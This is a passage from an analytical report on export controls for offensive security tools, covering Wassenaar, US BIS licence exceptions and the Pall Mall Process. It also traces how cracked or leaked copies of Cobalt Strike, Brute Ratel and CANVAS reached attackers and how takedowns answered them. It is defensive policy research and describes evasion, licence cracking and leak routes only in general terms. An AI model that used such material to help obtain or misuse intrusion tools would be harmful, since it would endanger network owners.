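Rapid7 attributed the change to new regulatory requirements, which it did not specify, and also mentioned increasing regulatory review of intrusion products. A Commerce Department table revised in April 2012, *License Exception ENC (740.17)*, already listed penetration testing among the restricted encryption products, so the restriction was not new in 2015. Perhaps the department had begun to apply the rule more strictly, or Rapid7 had only recently learned that it applied to Metasploit.

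The new process did not apply to the free Metasploit Framework. Published software generally falls outside the export regulations, although Rapid7 wrote that publishers of encryption code had to tell the government where they had published it.

### What the Wassenaar states agreed in 2013

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty states on which arms and dual-use goods to subject to export controls. Its lists are not binding. Each state decides how to write them into its own law, so the same product can need a licence in one country but not in another.

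In December 2013, Wassenaar members added two kinds of surveillance technology to the control list, on proposals from France and the United Kingdom. Non-governmental organisations had complained that repressive governments were using such products to eavesdrop on dissidents and reporters, according to *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019). The complaints were about products like Hacking Team's software.

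One of the new controls covered systems that search the internet traffic of a whole city or country for information about particular people. These have little to do with penetration testing. The other dealt with *intrusion software*, and its definition has two parts:

- The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections.
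- It must also either extract or change data on the device, or change the way a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside.

Cobalt Strike's Beacon appears to meet both conditions, since it is built to go unnoticed and carries out its operator's commands. An exploit that gets past Windows's protections and makes a program run the attacker's code also meets them. Nessus does not, because it finds flaws without using them to take data. BIS adds that the control excludes testing tools not designed to evade monitoring. Evasion, the feature that MDSec and Brute Ratel's developer advertise most, is therefore the feature most likely to bring a tool under the rule.

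The control covers equipment and software that generate intrusion software, direct it or deliver it to a target, as well as technical information for developing it, which the rules call "technology". The American list gives these the codes 4A005 (equipment), 4D004 (software) and 4E001.c (technology). The control does not cover intrusion software itself. BIS confirms that even an unpublished exploit is outside 4D004, though a military exploit may come under separate arms regulations.

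The rule covers the systems used to deliver and operate intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. A framework full of old exploits can therefore need a licence, while an expensive exploit like the one Netragard sold to Hacking Team does not need one under this rule. Controlling these systems reaches the surveillance companies, because a government that buys spyware mostly wants the system its officers use to infect phones and read the data sent back. If the rule had covered the intrusion software itself, anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop could have counted as an exporter.

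The drawback is that a red team's command-and-control framework is built in much the same way. Access Now, a digital rights group, examined the technical documents of existing products and concluded that the two controls covered only technologies with "no purpose other than for support of surveillance regimes". Nighthawk, a command-and-control framework that MDSec sells for authorised tests, is a counterexample because the British government controls its export.

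### The American proposal and its critics

The European Union adopted the new entries in October 2014, and they took effect at the end of that year. The United States normally reviews changes to the Wassenaar list before adopting them. On 20 May 2015, BIS proposed a version much harsher on vendors than the encryption rule.

By Rapid7's reading, every export of commercial Metasploit except those to Canada would have needed a licence. License Exception ENC would no longer have been available. BIS promised to look favourably on sales to American subsidiaries and some close allies, but it would normally have refused a licence for products that had or supported zero-day exploits or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence. Rapid7 feared that this policy could cover Metasploit.

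The proposal would also have affected people who weren't selling anything. An American consultant flying to London with the software on her laptop would have needed a licence. A company in Chicago would have needed one to send the tool to its own office in Frankfurt. It would also have needed one to give the tool to a foreign employee in Chicago, because American law treats some disclosures to foreigners inside the country as exports.

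BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lists three main complaints from the almost 300 comments: the definitions were too broad, licences would burden work that improved security, and the control on technology could cripple research.

The complaint about research was the most serious. An exploit was exempt, but an explanation of how to build one could count as technology for developing intrusion software. An American researcher who found a flaw in a German company's program could have sent the company her exploit without a licence, but perhaps not the notes explaining it, which the company would have needed to repair the flaw quickly. Other commenters worried that victims of an attack might need a licence before showing an infected machine to a foreign specialist.

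BIS published 32 answers to frequently asked questions, which drew more objections. In one, BIS said researchers could avoid the rule by publishing their exploits. That would have been a poor remedy for an unpatched flaw, because publication would also have told attackers about it. Rapid7 also thought the answer was incomplete, because most exploits contained encryption and researchers would still have had to follow the encryption rules.

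Aitel (2015) pointed out in *More Wassenaar, Sorry* that developers of free software were also at risk, because the exemption for Metasploit protected only the published product. Two programmers in different countries who wrote a Metasploit module together and then decided not to publish it might already have broken the law. He called the exemption "EXTREMELY FLIMSY LEGAL PROTECTION". Aitel sold CANVAS and so had an interest in looser rules, but his argument is still sound, because programmers share unfinished code long before they know whether they will release it.

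Access, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch signed joint comments that Lichtenbaum and colleagues cite among the objections to the text's breadth. These groups wanted limits on spyware but, like the vendors, thought the American draft needed changes.

In March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told industry groups that the United States would not adopt the intrusion-software controls. She promised to ask the other Wassenaar members to delete them.

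### The exemptions of 2017

The other members did not agree to delete the controls. A first attempt to renegotiate failed in 2016, but the Americans obtained three changes to the text in December 2017.

The members narrowed the control from tools for operating or communicating with intrusion software to tools for its "command and control", which describes a product like Cobalt Strike more closely and leaves out more ordinary software. They also exempted programs that only deliver updates the machine's owner has permitted. Critics had argued that without this exemption, the text could cover an antivirus program that updates itself.

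The third change helped researchers most. The control on technology no longer applied to *vulnerability disclosure* or *cyber incident response*. Vulnerability disclosure means finding a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for repairing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, so that it gets fixed. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

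Both exemptions depend on the recipient and the purpose. The researcher in the earlier example could send her notes to the German company, but she could not rely on the exemption to send them to a broker who resells exploits, because the broker is not responsible for repairing the program and doesn't want the flaw fixed. BIS later rejected requests to widen the definitions to cover general sharing among researchers, saying that much of what they shared, such as descriptions of attackers' methods, was already outside the control.

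The United States did not immediately adopt even the improved text. BIS left the intrusion and surveillance entries out of its October 2018 list update. By then some members of Congress were pressing for stricter controls. In May 2018 Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Chris Smith wrote to the Commerce Secretary that American companies were selling surveillance products to the Chinese authorities, and asked what new powers he needed.

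### License Exception ACE

BIS finally adopted the entries in an interim rule on 21 October 2021. It created a new license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), so that most sales would not need an individual licence. The conditions depend on a group of countries called Group D, which raise American concerns about national security, weapons proliferation or arms embargoes. An exporter cannot use ACE in any of these cases:

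- The product is going to an embargoed country.
- The customer is a government end user of a Group D country. There are narrow exceptions for incident-response teams, police and courts in a few friendlier members of the group, such as Israel and Taiwan.
- The customer is private but located in a Group D country that the United States lists for national security or an arms embargo. Banks, insurers, civil hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies are exempt. So are exports for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
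- The exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a system without the permission of its owner, operator or administrator.

The last condition applies in every country, including friendly ones, and comes closest to distinguishing a test from an attack. Fortra's general contract forbids unauthorised use in nearly the same words. An exporter still has to find out what the customer intends, so the condition depends on the vendor's own screening.

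Besides ministries, *government end user* includes international organisations, state research institutes and anyone acting on a government's behalf. A utility, airport or railway also counts if the state owns at least 25% of its voting shares or can appoint most of its board. A freelance tester in Beijing who was a private customer would become a government end user if a ministry hired her.

BIS gives an example of how easily a company could break this rule. An American security specialist plans to train the security staff of a corporate partner in a Group D country. Under ACE, the specialist can give them the training and tools without a licence. Then the partner mentions that it has also invited a few local officials, who may bring technical consultants. The specialist now needs a licence, even though the course hasn't changed.

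One company objected that it would have to check researchers for links to governments before talking to them. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to do this, but kept the rule because a Group D government could otherwise get the products through a contractor. This is reasonable, since buyers do use intermediaries, as Hacking Team did to buy from Netragard.

The interim rule took effect on 7 March 2022, after a 45-day delay. It had attracted 12 comments, compared with almost 300 in 2015. Critics may have found the narrower text acceptable or grown tired of the subject after six years. BIS published the final rule in the Federal Register (2022) on 26 May. It made the definition of a government end user more specific and corrected a mistake that had let too many customers in friendlier Group D countries receive tools. It also closed a gap between ACE and the older encryption exception.

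### Which rule applies to a tool with encryption

A product such as Cobalt Strike could fall under both 5D002, because it uses encryption, and 4D004, because it controls intrusion software. BIS decided that 5D002 applies as long as the encryption is present and usable. Cobalt Strike therefore stayed in 5D002, and Fortra could keep using License Exception ENC. If Fortra removed the encryption or securely disabled it, the product could move to 4D004 and License Exception ACE would apply. Parts of the source code unrelated to encryption can also fall under the newer intrusion-software rule if Fortra exports them separately.

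This left a loophole in 2021. An exporter could not use ACE if it had reason to know that the customer would attack other people's systems, but ENC had no such condition. An exporter could have added encryption to its tool and used ENC instead. In 2022 BIS copied the condition into ENC for penetration tools, password-cracking products and automated tools for analysing network vulnerabilities.

The two exceptions still treat some customers differently. The table shows how each applies to four exports by an American vendor, assuming that no sanctions or red flags prevent the export and that the vendor has completed the classification and waiting period for ENC.

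| Export | Tool with usable encryption (5D002, ENC) | Tool without it (4D004, ACE) |
|---|---|---|
| Command-and-control framework to a French bank | No licence | No licence |
| Same tool to a police force in China | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Same tool to a private tester in China with no government clients | No licence | Licence needed, unless the export qualifies as vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
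| Exploit sent privately to a German software maker for repair | No licence, by BIS's general answer | No licence; the exploit is outside the rule and the explanation is exempt |

The vendor can sell to the French bank without a licence, because France is an American ally and the bank is a private customer. It could also sell to a French police force without a licence under either exception. To sell to the Chinese police force, it needs a licence whether or not the tool is encrypted. For a police force in a country that is neither on the Supplement 3 list of American allies nor in Group D, it would need a licence only for the encrypted version.

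For a private tester in China, adding encryption to the tool removes the need for a licence, even though it makes the tool more useful for attacking a network unnoticed. The 2022 amendment did not change this, because it copied only the condition about unauthorised use. A vendor also cannot qualify for the exemptions in ACE just by describing the sale as defensive. BIS says the customer must be responsible for repairing a flaw or handling an incident, so wanting to help it improve its security is not enough.

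BIS's answer about the exploit reassures researchers, but it covers the intrusion-software rule and does not mention encryption. In 2015 Rapid7 argued that encrypted exploits would still be subject to the encryption rules, even if no rule controlled exploits themselves. A cautious researcher would want that point settled in writing before sending one abroad.

Testers who travel or work remotely have more freedom than they would have had under the 2015 proposal. An exception for tools of the trade usually lets them take their tools to a client abroad on a laptop. BIS does not count running the software from a server in the United States as an export, which is also relevant to companies that offer AI models only on their own servers. But leaving a copy on the foreign client's network can count as an export.

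### Nighthawk under British law

The British government classified Nighthawk under 4D004, the intrusion-software code, rather than as an encryption product. The American rule that encryption takes priority comes from notes that BIS added to its own control list. The two governments therefore put the same kind of product, Cobalt Strike and Nighthawk, under different codes.

Because of the classification, MDSec needs a licence for every export from the United Kingdom, even to a bank in Paris. It relies on open general licences, which it obtained after the trade department vetted the company, and which cover many sales to a fixed set of countries. Those licences would not cover a sale to a private testing firm in Singapore, but Fortra could sell the same firm Cobalt Strike under ENC without an individual licence, subject to its own checks.

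MDSec's refusals elsewhere are partly its own choice, because it does not apply for individual licences. The paperwork may have made that choice easier, since each application would take time and MDSec would lose the sale if the licence were denied.

### Evidence of effect

BIS forecast that its 2021 rule would lead to 170 extra licence applications a year, 50 of them under the new codes for intrusion tools and the technology behind them. The other 120 came from a count of shipments in older, broader categories that the rule also affected. The estimate of 50 is a rough guess, because BIS had no sales figures for intrusion tools and derived it from a much larger total for exports of computer and telecommunications services.

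BIS estimated the total cost to exporters nationwide at $2,520 a year, based on 170 applications taking 29.6 minutes each at $30 an hour. One commenter called this a gross underestimation, and BIS replied that nobody had supplied a better figure. The commenter was surely right, because the estimate covers filling in the form but not deciding whether one is needed, which might include, for example, finding out who owns 25% of a foreign airport.

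These forecasts do not show how many licences BIS later granted or refused. In *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, Bromley and Brockmann (2026) recommend that governments share and publish approvals and denials, which would make the controls easier to judge. They also say that the controls are complex to enforce and that governments lack guidance on applying them to intrusion tools.

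The evidence is somewhat better for spyware. SIPRI found that export controls and sanctions had brought "significant results" against the spread and misuse of surveillance tools. In an earlier article, it said controls had prevented some unlicensed transfers or led to their prosecution. But a successful case against a spyware company is weak evidence of whether licences kept exploit frameworks from criminals.

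Export controls are hard to enforce on both kinds of product because software crosses borders as a download, which customs officers can't physically inspect, and because investigators need digital forensics skills that a licensing office may not have. The controls work best on companies that file the paperwork voluntarily. The clearest effect on penetration-testing vendors is that Rapid7 and MDSec changed their behaviour because of export law, although most of the buyers they refused or delayed were probably honest.

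The European Union also has a broader rule. Since 2021, an exporter that learns a customer is likely to use a surveillance product in human rights violations has had to seek approval to export it, even if the product is not on any control list. SIPRI reports that the rule has seen limited use. The duty begins only when the exporter becomes aware of the likely misuse, which is a weakness because exporters that do not look into their customers are less likely to find out.

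According to *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR, an online edition of US regulations, ACE still has the structure that BIS gave it in 2022. The main 2025 change that could affect vendors was the rule on affiliates of listed companies, which BIS suspended within two months.

### The Pall Mall Process

Export controls apply only in countries that adopt them. British intelligence says about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking capabilities. In February 2024, the United Kingdom and France launched the Pall Mall Process to agree on standards for this trade. The process covers spyware, vulnerabilities, hackers for hire and related technology. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that 27 countries have signed its code of practice for states. Israel and India, where important vendors are based, had not joined the process by July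 2026.

The organisers next invited sellers and others to describe good practice, in *UK and France seek views on commercial cyber intrusion industry practices* (2025). They received 68 responses, 27 from private industry. The respondents considered customer vetting and information about a company's real owners essential, but a summary that Panagiotopoulos saw described wide differences in how companies applied them. MDSec asked about owners and Immunity did not mention them, which would fit that description.

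On 11 November 2026, 14 governments, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, endorsed guidelines for the commercial hacking industry. About two-thirds of the 43 countries represented at the conference did not endorse them. Under the guidelines, companies should vet customers, build in technical safeguards, keep systems for reporting abuse, and stop sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). The guidelines also recommend that companies comply with export controls and continuously monitor who can use their products (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*).

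A vendor like MDSec already does much of this. Stopping support is harder, because a customer who has installed Cobalt Strike can apparently keep using it until the licence file expires. Access Now had asked for mandatory kill switches, which would let a vendor disable such a copy, but the governments did not require them.

The guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalties. Martin expects any pressure to come from governments, which buy the tools and license their export. That could work with a company that wants government contracts, but it gives governments little leverage over one whose customers are in countries that have not endorsed the guidelines.

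The code for states has produced poor results in its first year and a half. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) cites a study that found little evidence that any signatory had changed how it handled intrusion tools. Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven signatories, including the United States and France. The Accord is an industry group that campaigns against these companies, so it is not neutral. But Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, who thought the new guidelines had good momentum, told Starks that there was no clear way to track what individual countries were doing.

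## How restricted tools reached attackers, and how copies were traced and removed

Britain's National Crime Agency says that criminals have downloaded pirated copies of Cobalt Strike from illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s, and that the software became known as the "go-to" tool for breaking into networks. These criminals never had to deal with the vendor, so its screening and export checks did not affect them. Other attackers got restricted tools by posing as customers, or from someone who worked for a real customer.

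### Stolen and cracked copies

Criminals stole older versions of Cobalt Strike "in rare circumstances" and cracked them, according to a statement by Europol, the EU's police agency, quoted in Security Affairs' *Operation Morpheus took down 593 Cobalt Strike servers used by threat actors*. The thefts may well have been rare, but many people can download the same stolen copy. The National Crime Agency thought the product's free training guides and videos were one reason why criminals needed so little skill or money to use it.

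The licence check was meant to stop stolen copies from running, but crackers disabled it. Fortra has since changed Cobalt Strike to block the methods that worked on older versions, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023). The changes protect new releases, but the old copies still circulate, and they still work wherever defenders fail to recognise them.

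In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy of a penetration-testing tool against Ireland's public health service, after tricking an employee with a phishing email and a malicious spreadsheet. They spent weeks moving through the hospitals' systems. By the time they demanded a ransom, they controlled more than 80% of the IT system, and an organisation of over 100,000 people had to go offline, according to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*.

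The evidence that criminals use cracked copies is strong, since police forces, Microsoft and Fortra all found them. The evidence about how the first copies got out is much weaker, and individual cases can be hard to judge. In February 2021 Amnesty International reported that an attack group called Ocean Lotus had targeted Vietnamese human rights defenders, and a human rights organisation asked Cobalt Strike's vendor to respond. Darwin (2021), who ran the product at HelpSystems (now Fortra), replied that the company vetted every buyer and that groups like Ocean Lotus would inevitably obtain pirated versions.

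He was probably right, because pirated copies were easy to find. But he gave no evidence about this copy, and a vendor whose screening had failed might say the same. The company could have asked for a sample and checked it for a customer number, but his letter does not mention this. Five days later the company added that its export compliance programme "denies adversary access to Cobalt Strike", which is hard to reconcile with the first reply.

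In 2021, somebody leaked version 7.26 of CANVAS online. Immunity had released that version the previous September. eSentire, a security company, warned that the leak gave people with little skill access to more than 800 exploits and let them carry out "point and click attacks". It listed 11 flaws whose exploits Immunity had added in the two latest versions. Five of those flaws had severity scores of 9.8 or more out of 10.

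According to eSentire, the leak introduced no zero-days, so it mainly endangered owners who had not installed their patches. Tarn Freight's file server, a year behind on patches, would have been an easy target. An exploit pack loses value as people patch their machines, but Cobalt Strike does not depend on any particular flaw, so an old copy loses value mainly as defenders get better at detecting it.

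Immunity had few controls that could have prevented the leak, and relied on every customer to keep the product secret and secure. eSentire did not identify the leaker, who could have been a customer or a thief who had broken into a customer's network or Immunity's own.

### How attackers got Brute Ratel

In May 2022 somebody uploaded a file disguised as a job applicant's CV to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs. None of the 56 programs that checked it flagged it as malicious. Unit 42 found Brute Ratel inside. It then identified 41 internet addresses it considered malicious, nine samples of Brute Ratel, and three more affected organisations in North and South America.

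The packaging of the file resembled the work of APT29, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. Unit 42 said that this alone was not enough to identify the attacker. (A red team that a client had hired to imitate APT29 would package its files the same way.)

Chetan Nayak, Brute Ratel's developer, accepted that someone had misused his product. He said an aggrieved employee of one of his customers had leaked the licence, according to SC Media's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers*. Brute Ratel's payloads contain information about the licensee, so Nayak was able to identify and revoke the licence the attackers had used.

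Screening could not have prevented this leak if the customer was genuine. The customer's security should have prevented it, for example by limiting which employees could copy the software and its key. We have only Nayak's word that an employee was responsible, and blaming a disgruntled employee is less embarrassing for a vendor than admitting a mistake in its vetting.

Vitali Kremez, chief executive of the security company AdvIntel, described a different route. He said that former members of the Conti ransomware gang had set up fake American companies to pass Brute Ratel's verification, and that in one case they had used the product in targeted attacks. Both accounts can be true because they concern different licences.

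Screening should have caught the fake companies. Asking buyers to name their beneficial owner, as MDSec does, would have made the fraud harder, though a gang can pay somebody to pose as the owner.

The story is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. SC Media's account does not name the companies. The Center for Internet Security also described fake companies, while SANS, a security training organisation, wrote only that others had reported them. All three accounts may come from Kremez.

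Then, on 13 September 2022, somebody uploaded a valid copy of Brute Ratel itself, version 1.2.2, to VirusTotal, where paying users can download files that others upload. Nayak said that a Russian-speaking group called Molecules cracked it. *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground* (BushidoToken, 2022) documents posts about the cracked version on five large crime forums and on Telegram and Discord.

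Nayak publicly accused MDSec, which sells the rival tool Nighthawk, of leaking the copy and uploading it. BushidoToken calls the accusation unfounded and disproven, and says nobody knows who uploaded the file. The uploader could even have been a defender who found the program on a network and wanted to check it.

Some criminals already had Brute Ratel by then. Sophos, another security company, had found it in a ransomware case in July, two months before the upload. MITRE ATT&CK records that the cracked version led to further use by attackers. But in *The Phantom Menace*, a 2023 report for Sophos, Gallagher wrote that criminal use had faded after an initial flurry.

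### Core Impact and Iran

Security researchers have reported that Rocket Kitten, a hacking group linked to Iran, used Core Impact, even though the American embargo made a direct sale to Iran illegal. This is weak evidence that Core Security's checks failed, because traces of Core Impact in an attack don't show where the attackers got it. They could have bought it through a company in another country, found a cracked copy, or taken one from a customer.

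The link to a country is also less certain than an invoice address would be, because researchers usually infer where a group is based from its targets, methods and mistakes.

The evidence of how attackers get round an embargo is better for Cobalt Strike. Microsoft observed people using cracked copies while acting in the interests of the governments of Iran, Russia, China and Vietnam. A vendor can refuse an order from Iran, but that doesn't stop someone there from downloading a cracked copy.

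### How common cracked copies of Cobalt Strike were

Microsoft, Fortra and the police have published figures on the abuse of Cobalt Strike. The most quoted, a fall of 80%, comes from Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*, a progress report from early 2025. The figures count different things, so they can't be combined into one trend.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Source |
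|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.5 million | Devices that attackers tried to infect using cracked copies | Two years to 2023 | Microsoft |
| More than 68 | Ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations, in more than 19 countries | To April 2023 | Microsoft |
| 690 | Internet addresses with unlicensed copies that police and companies reported to providers | One week in June 2024 | National Crime Agency |
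| More than 200 | Malicious domains seized | Two years to early 2025 | Fortra |
| 80% fall | Unauthorised copies observed in use | Two years to early 2025 | Fortra |

The 1.5 million figure counts attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many succeeded. The 68 attacks involved ransomware families that Microsoft associates with cracked copies, but investigators did not necessarily find a cracked copy in each attack.

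The 690 addresses belonged to servers that controlled implants. A criminal can install the same cracked copy on several servers, and each server can control implants on many machines, so there could be far fewer than 690 criminals and far more than 690 victims. The best measure of Cobalt Strike's importance to attackers would be the share of all break-ins that involved it, but none of these figures measures that.

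### What a shared identifier shows

Cobalt Strike's payloads carry a customer number, as the section on licences explained. If someone cracks a copy without changing its number, everyone who downloads that copy produces payloads with the same number. Suppose 200 people download a cracked copy numbered 4417 from a forum, and a hospital in Ohio and a bank in Milan later both find 4417 in payloads on their networks. Their attackers' copies probably have a common origin, but the attackers may never have heard of each other.

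A rare number is more useful to investigators. If 4417 had appeared in only three attacks, all in the same month and against the same kind of victim, investigators could reasonably suspect that one group was behind them. They therefore need to know how widely a number has spread before they draw conclusions from a match.

Criminals also work for each other. SecurityWeek reported that the people a 2023 lawsuit accused of using cracked copies included initial access brokers, who break into networks and sell the access, and members of several ransomware gangs. The number in an implant might therefore lead to the broker's copy even if a ransomware gang carried out the extortion.

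The vendor can check a number against its sales records, but a victim who asks may not get an answer. Strategic Cyber, Mudge's company, refused informal requests from private organisations to analyse files or say whether suspicious activity was a customer's test. It investigated tips but usually could not share what it found, so the hospital in Ohio could have helped it find a leak without learning whose copy had leaked. Fortra does help its own customers find out whether someone has compromised their licences, according to Microsoft.

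### What revocation does to a copy that already runs

After tracing a copy, the vendor can revoke its licence, but this works only if the software still checks for a valid one. Nayak could revoke Brute Ratel licences at first, but the cracked version no longer made that check, as SC Media's *Brute Ratel post exploitation kit shared in hacking forums* reported.

On 30 November 2026 Fortra took Cobalt Strike's download server offline after detecting what it called an "AI-driven cybersecurity event". It then revoked every current licence key. On 7 December the company announced a new version in *Cobalt Strike 4.13.1 and License Reissuance* (Harrison, 2026). The new version has the same features as 4.13 but rejects the old licences, so customers need new licence files.

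Revocation stopped the old licences from working with the new version, but copies of 4.13 that customers are already using for a test will keep working until their licences expire. Ordinary releases have much the same effect, because each licence file works with only one version.

Fortra probably could not have shut down the running copies, given how its licence files work. A shutdown would also have disrupted honest red teams during exercises, without affecting anyone with a cracked copy.

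Honest customers still had some trouble. *Cobalt Strike licenses revoked by Fortra after security incident* (Zorz, 2026) reported on 8 December that the download service was still offline and Fortra hoped to send everyone a new licence by the end of that week.

Nobody has shown that Cobalt Strike leaked in this incident. Fortra believes that neither its customers' information nor the download packages were affected. But Martin (2026), in *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after ‘AI-driven’ security incident*, noted that the company had not said how the attackers got in, what they accessed, whether they obtained any licensing material, what part AI played or why it revoked every licence. Stolen licence files would be an obvious reason to replace them all, though Fortra may have been cautious.

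### The 2023 court order

Vendors cannot revoke cracked copies, so Fortra and its partners targeted the servers that criminals ran them on. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York granted an order to Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that healthcare companies use to share information about threats. The order allowed them to disrupt the infrastructure behind cracked copies of Cobalt Strike and the abuse of Microsoft's software.

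The plaintiffs relied partly on copyright, which binds pirates even though Fortra's licence contract does not. They argued that criminals had altered and abused Fortra's and Microsoft's code. Microsoft was involved because attackers had used its development kits and programming interfaces in their malware, and in some attacks had used its code to disable antivirus software.

The plaintiffs did not know the defendants' identities, so the complaint named 16 "John Does", described as members of the Conti, BlackCat and LockBit ransomware groups, members of the Evil Corp crime group, and access brokers. The defendants were not going to obey a New York court, but its order helped the plaintiffs get internet providers and national response teams to act against the servers.

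If a server goes offline, the criminal loses contact with the implants it controls on infected machines. The plaintiffs could also take over the domain names and addresses that the servers used. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, said in its *Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals* that this would "release the infected systems from control of the cybercriminals".

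Fortra and its partners have since seized more than 200 domains and "sinkholed" them, redirecting their traffic to a harmless destination. An implant that tries to reach its old server then receives no commands. The sinkhole's operator can often see which infected machines are connecting and warn their owners.

Criminals keep their cracked copies and can install them on other servers, and implants may remain on victims' machines until someone removes them. Microsoft expected the criminals to try again and called the operation "not one and done". It had also found malicious servers in Russia and China, where providers have little reason to obey an American court. Later in 2023, Microsoft said the number of infected internet addresses had "plummeted" since the court order, but it gave no figure in that summary.

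Bob Erdman, who leads Fortra's research and development, told ITPro that the company also tries to stop the copies from spreading on file-sharing sites, social media and dark-web markets (*Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow*). It sends notices until a site removes the copy, then watches in case it comes back. This is slow work, but a cracked copy is less dangerous when novices can't find it.

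### Operation Morpheus

Police used a similar approach in Operation Morpheus, in the last week of June 2024. The operation was the result of more than two and a half years of work led by the National Crime Agency, with forces from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States. Europol coordinated the international work.

The investigators identified 690 instances of malicious Cobalt Strike software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them (86%) were offline. The police took down some servers themselves. They and private companies also sent abuse notifications to providers, many of which may not have known what their customers were running.

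Security companies and non-profit groups had supplied much of the information, sharing more than 730 pieces of intelligence with the police. These contained almost 1.2 million indicators of compromise. Indicators are traces that can reveal an attack, such as addresses and file fingerprints, so the figure is not a count of servers or victims.

The 86% success rate is high, but it covers only the servers the investigators had found, and only their status at the end of that week. The agency did not say how many of the 593 came back at new addresses. It also mentioned no arrests in its announcement, so the people who ran the servers were presumably free to rent others.

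### The 80% fall

Fortra wrote in early 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild had fallen by 80% over the previous two years, roughly the period since the court order. TechTarget's *Cobalt Strike abuse drops 80% following takedown campaign* attributes the figure to Erdman and Peter Ceelen, both of Fortra, so it comes from the company whose product criminals were abusing.

Fortra published neither a starting count nor a method. ITPro reports that the figure refers to copies observed each day. Fortra does not explain what it counts as one copy, how it tells a pirate's server from a customer's, or whether it searched equally hard throughout the two years.

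The daily count of running servers matters because it depends on how long each server survives. Suppose criminals set up 20 new servers a day and each lasts 35 days. On a typical day, 700 are running. If faster takedowns cut each server's life to seven days, only 140 are running, a fall of 80%, even though criminals still set up 20 a day.

These numbers are invented, but Fortra did speed up its takedowns. It says the average time between detecting a server and removing it has fallen to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Some of the 80% fall may therefore reflect servers being removed sooner, and the number of criminals using the software may have fallen by less. Faster removal still helps, because an intruder who loses a server after six days has less time to reach the victim's backups.

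Some copies may also have moved to places where Fortra is less likely to detect them. Erdman expected criminals to move their servers to regions where Fortra and the police would find them harder to target, and to use other frameworks more. If Fortra detects less in those regions, its count would fall even if the copies were still running.

The court order, the police operation and the constant notices to providers make a large fall plausible, but the exact figure deserves little weight. People have also overstated what it shows. ITPro reported it in a headline as an 80% cut in misuse of the tool. Martin was still citing it in December 2026, as a drop in malicious use, which suggests that Fortra had not published a newer figure.

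Attackers were still using Cobalt Strike when Fortra published its figure. The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) describes intruders who kept intermittent access to one organisation's network for nearly two months, using both Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel.

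## Whether restricting sales slowed attackers

Even if Fortra's figure of an 80% fall in unauthorised copies is exact, it shows only that criminals were running Cobalt Strike less. They could have switched to another tool and attacked as often as before, though switching might still have taken time or money. Several companies count the tools attackers use, which is useful for studying switching but reveals little about the number or cost of attacks.

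### How many attackers used Cobalt Strike

Screening did not stop criminals from adopting Cobalt Strike. Recorded Future's *2021 Adversary Infrastructure Report* (2022) counts 1,441 Cobalt Strike servers in 2020 and 3,691 in 2021, when Cobalt Strike's vendor was already vetting buyers. Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about attackers, finds the servers by scanning the internet. It can't reliably tell criminals' servers from red teams', and it attributes part of the rise to better scanning. BlackBerry, which also analysed Cobalt Strike's Beacon files, found about 6,000 servers in 2021.

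Most of the attackers probably never dealt with the vendor's sales staff. PwC and BlackBerry found that most of the Cobalt Strike deployments whose payloads they saw came from cracked or trial copies, according to Recorded Future's *Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020*. By 2021, access brokers were also setting up Cobalt Strike servers for their clients, who then didn't need their own copy.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports the share of the company's break-in investigations that involved Beacon. The table shows that share beside Recorded Future's server counts. Later changes in the counts come from Recorded Future's *2022 Adversary Infrastructure Report*, *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) and *2025 Year in Review* (2026).

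| Year | Investigations with Beacon (Mandiant) | Cobalt Strike servers (Recorded Future) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% | 1,441 |
| 2021 | 28% | 3,691 |
| 2022 | 15% | About twice the 2021 level |
| 2023 | 10% | – |
| 2024 | 5% | Up 65% on 2023 |
| 2025 | 2% | Slightly down on 2024 |

The two measures moved in opposite directions in 2022 and 2024. Mandiant's measure is better evidence about attacks, because Recorded Future also counts servers that red teams use lawfully. Faster takedowns might have raised Recorded Future's yearly count, since a criminal who replaces a lost server adds a second one to the total.

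But Mandiant's figure is a share of its cases, and some newer attacks need no implant. In 2025 one group phoned employees, persuaded them to hand over passwords and authorise a malicious app, and copied their employers' data from online services. More cases like this would lower Beacon's share even if attackers used it as often as before.

The takedowns can't have caused the whole fall either, because Beacon's share nearly halved in 2022, before the New York court order of March 2023. Researchers had been publishing ways to recognise Cobalt Strike's servers and read its traffic, which may have put some attackers off using it.

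### Whether they switched

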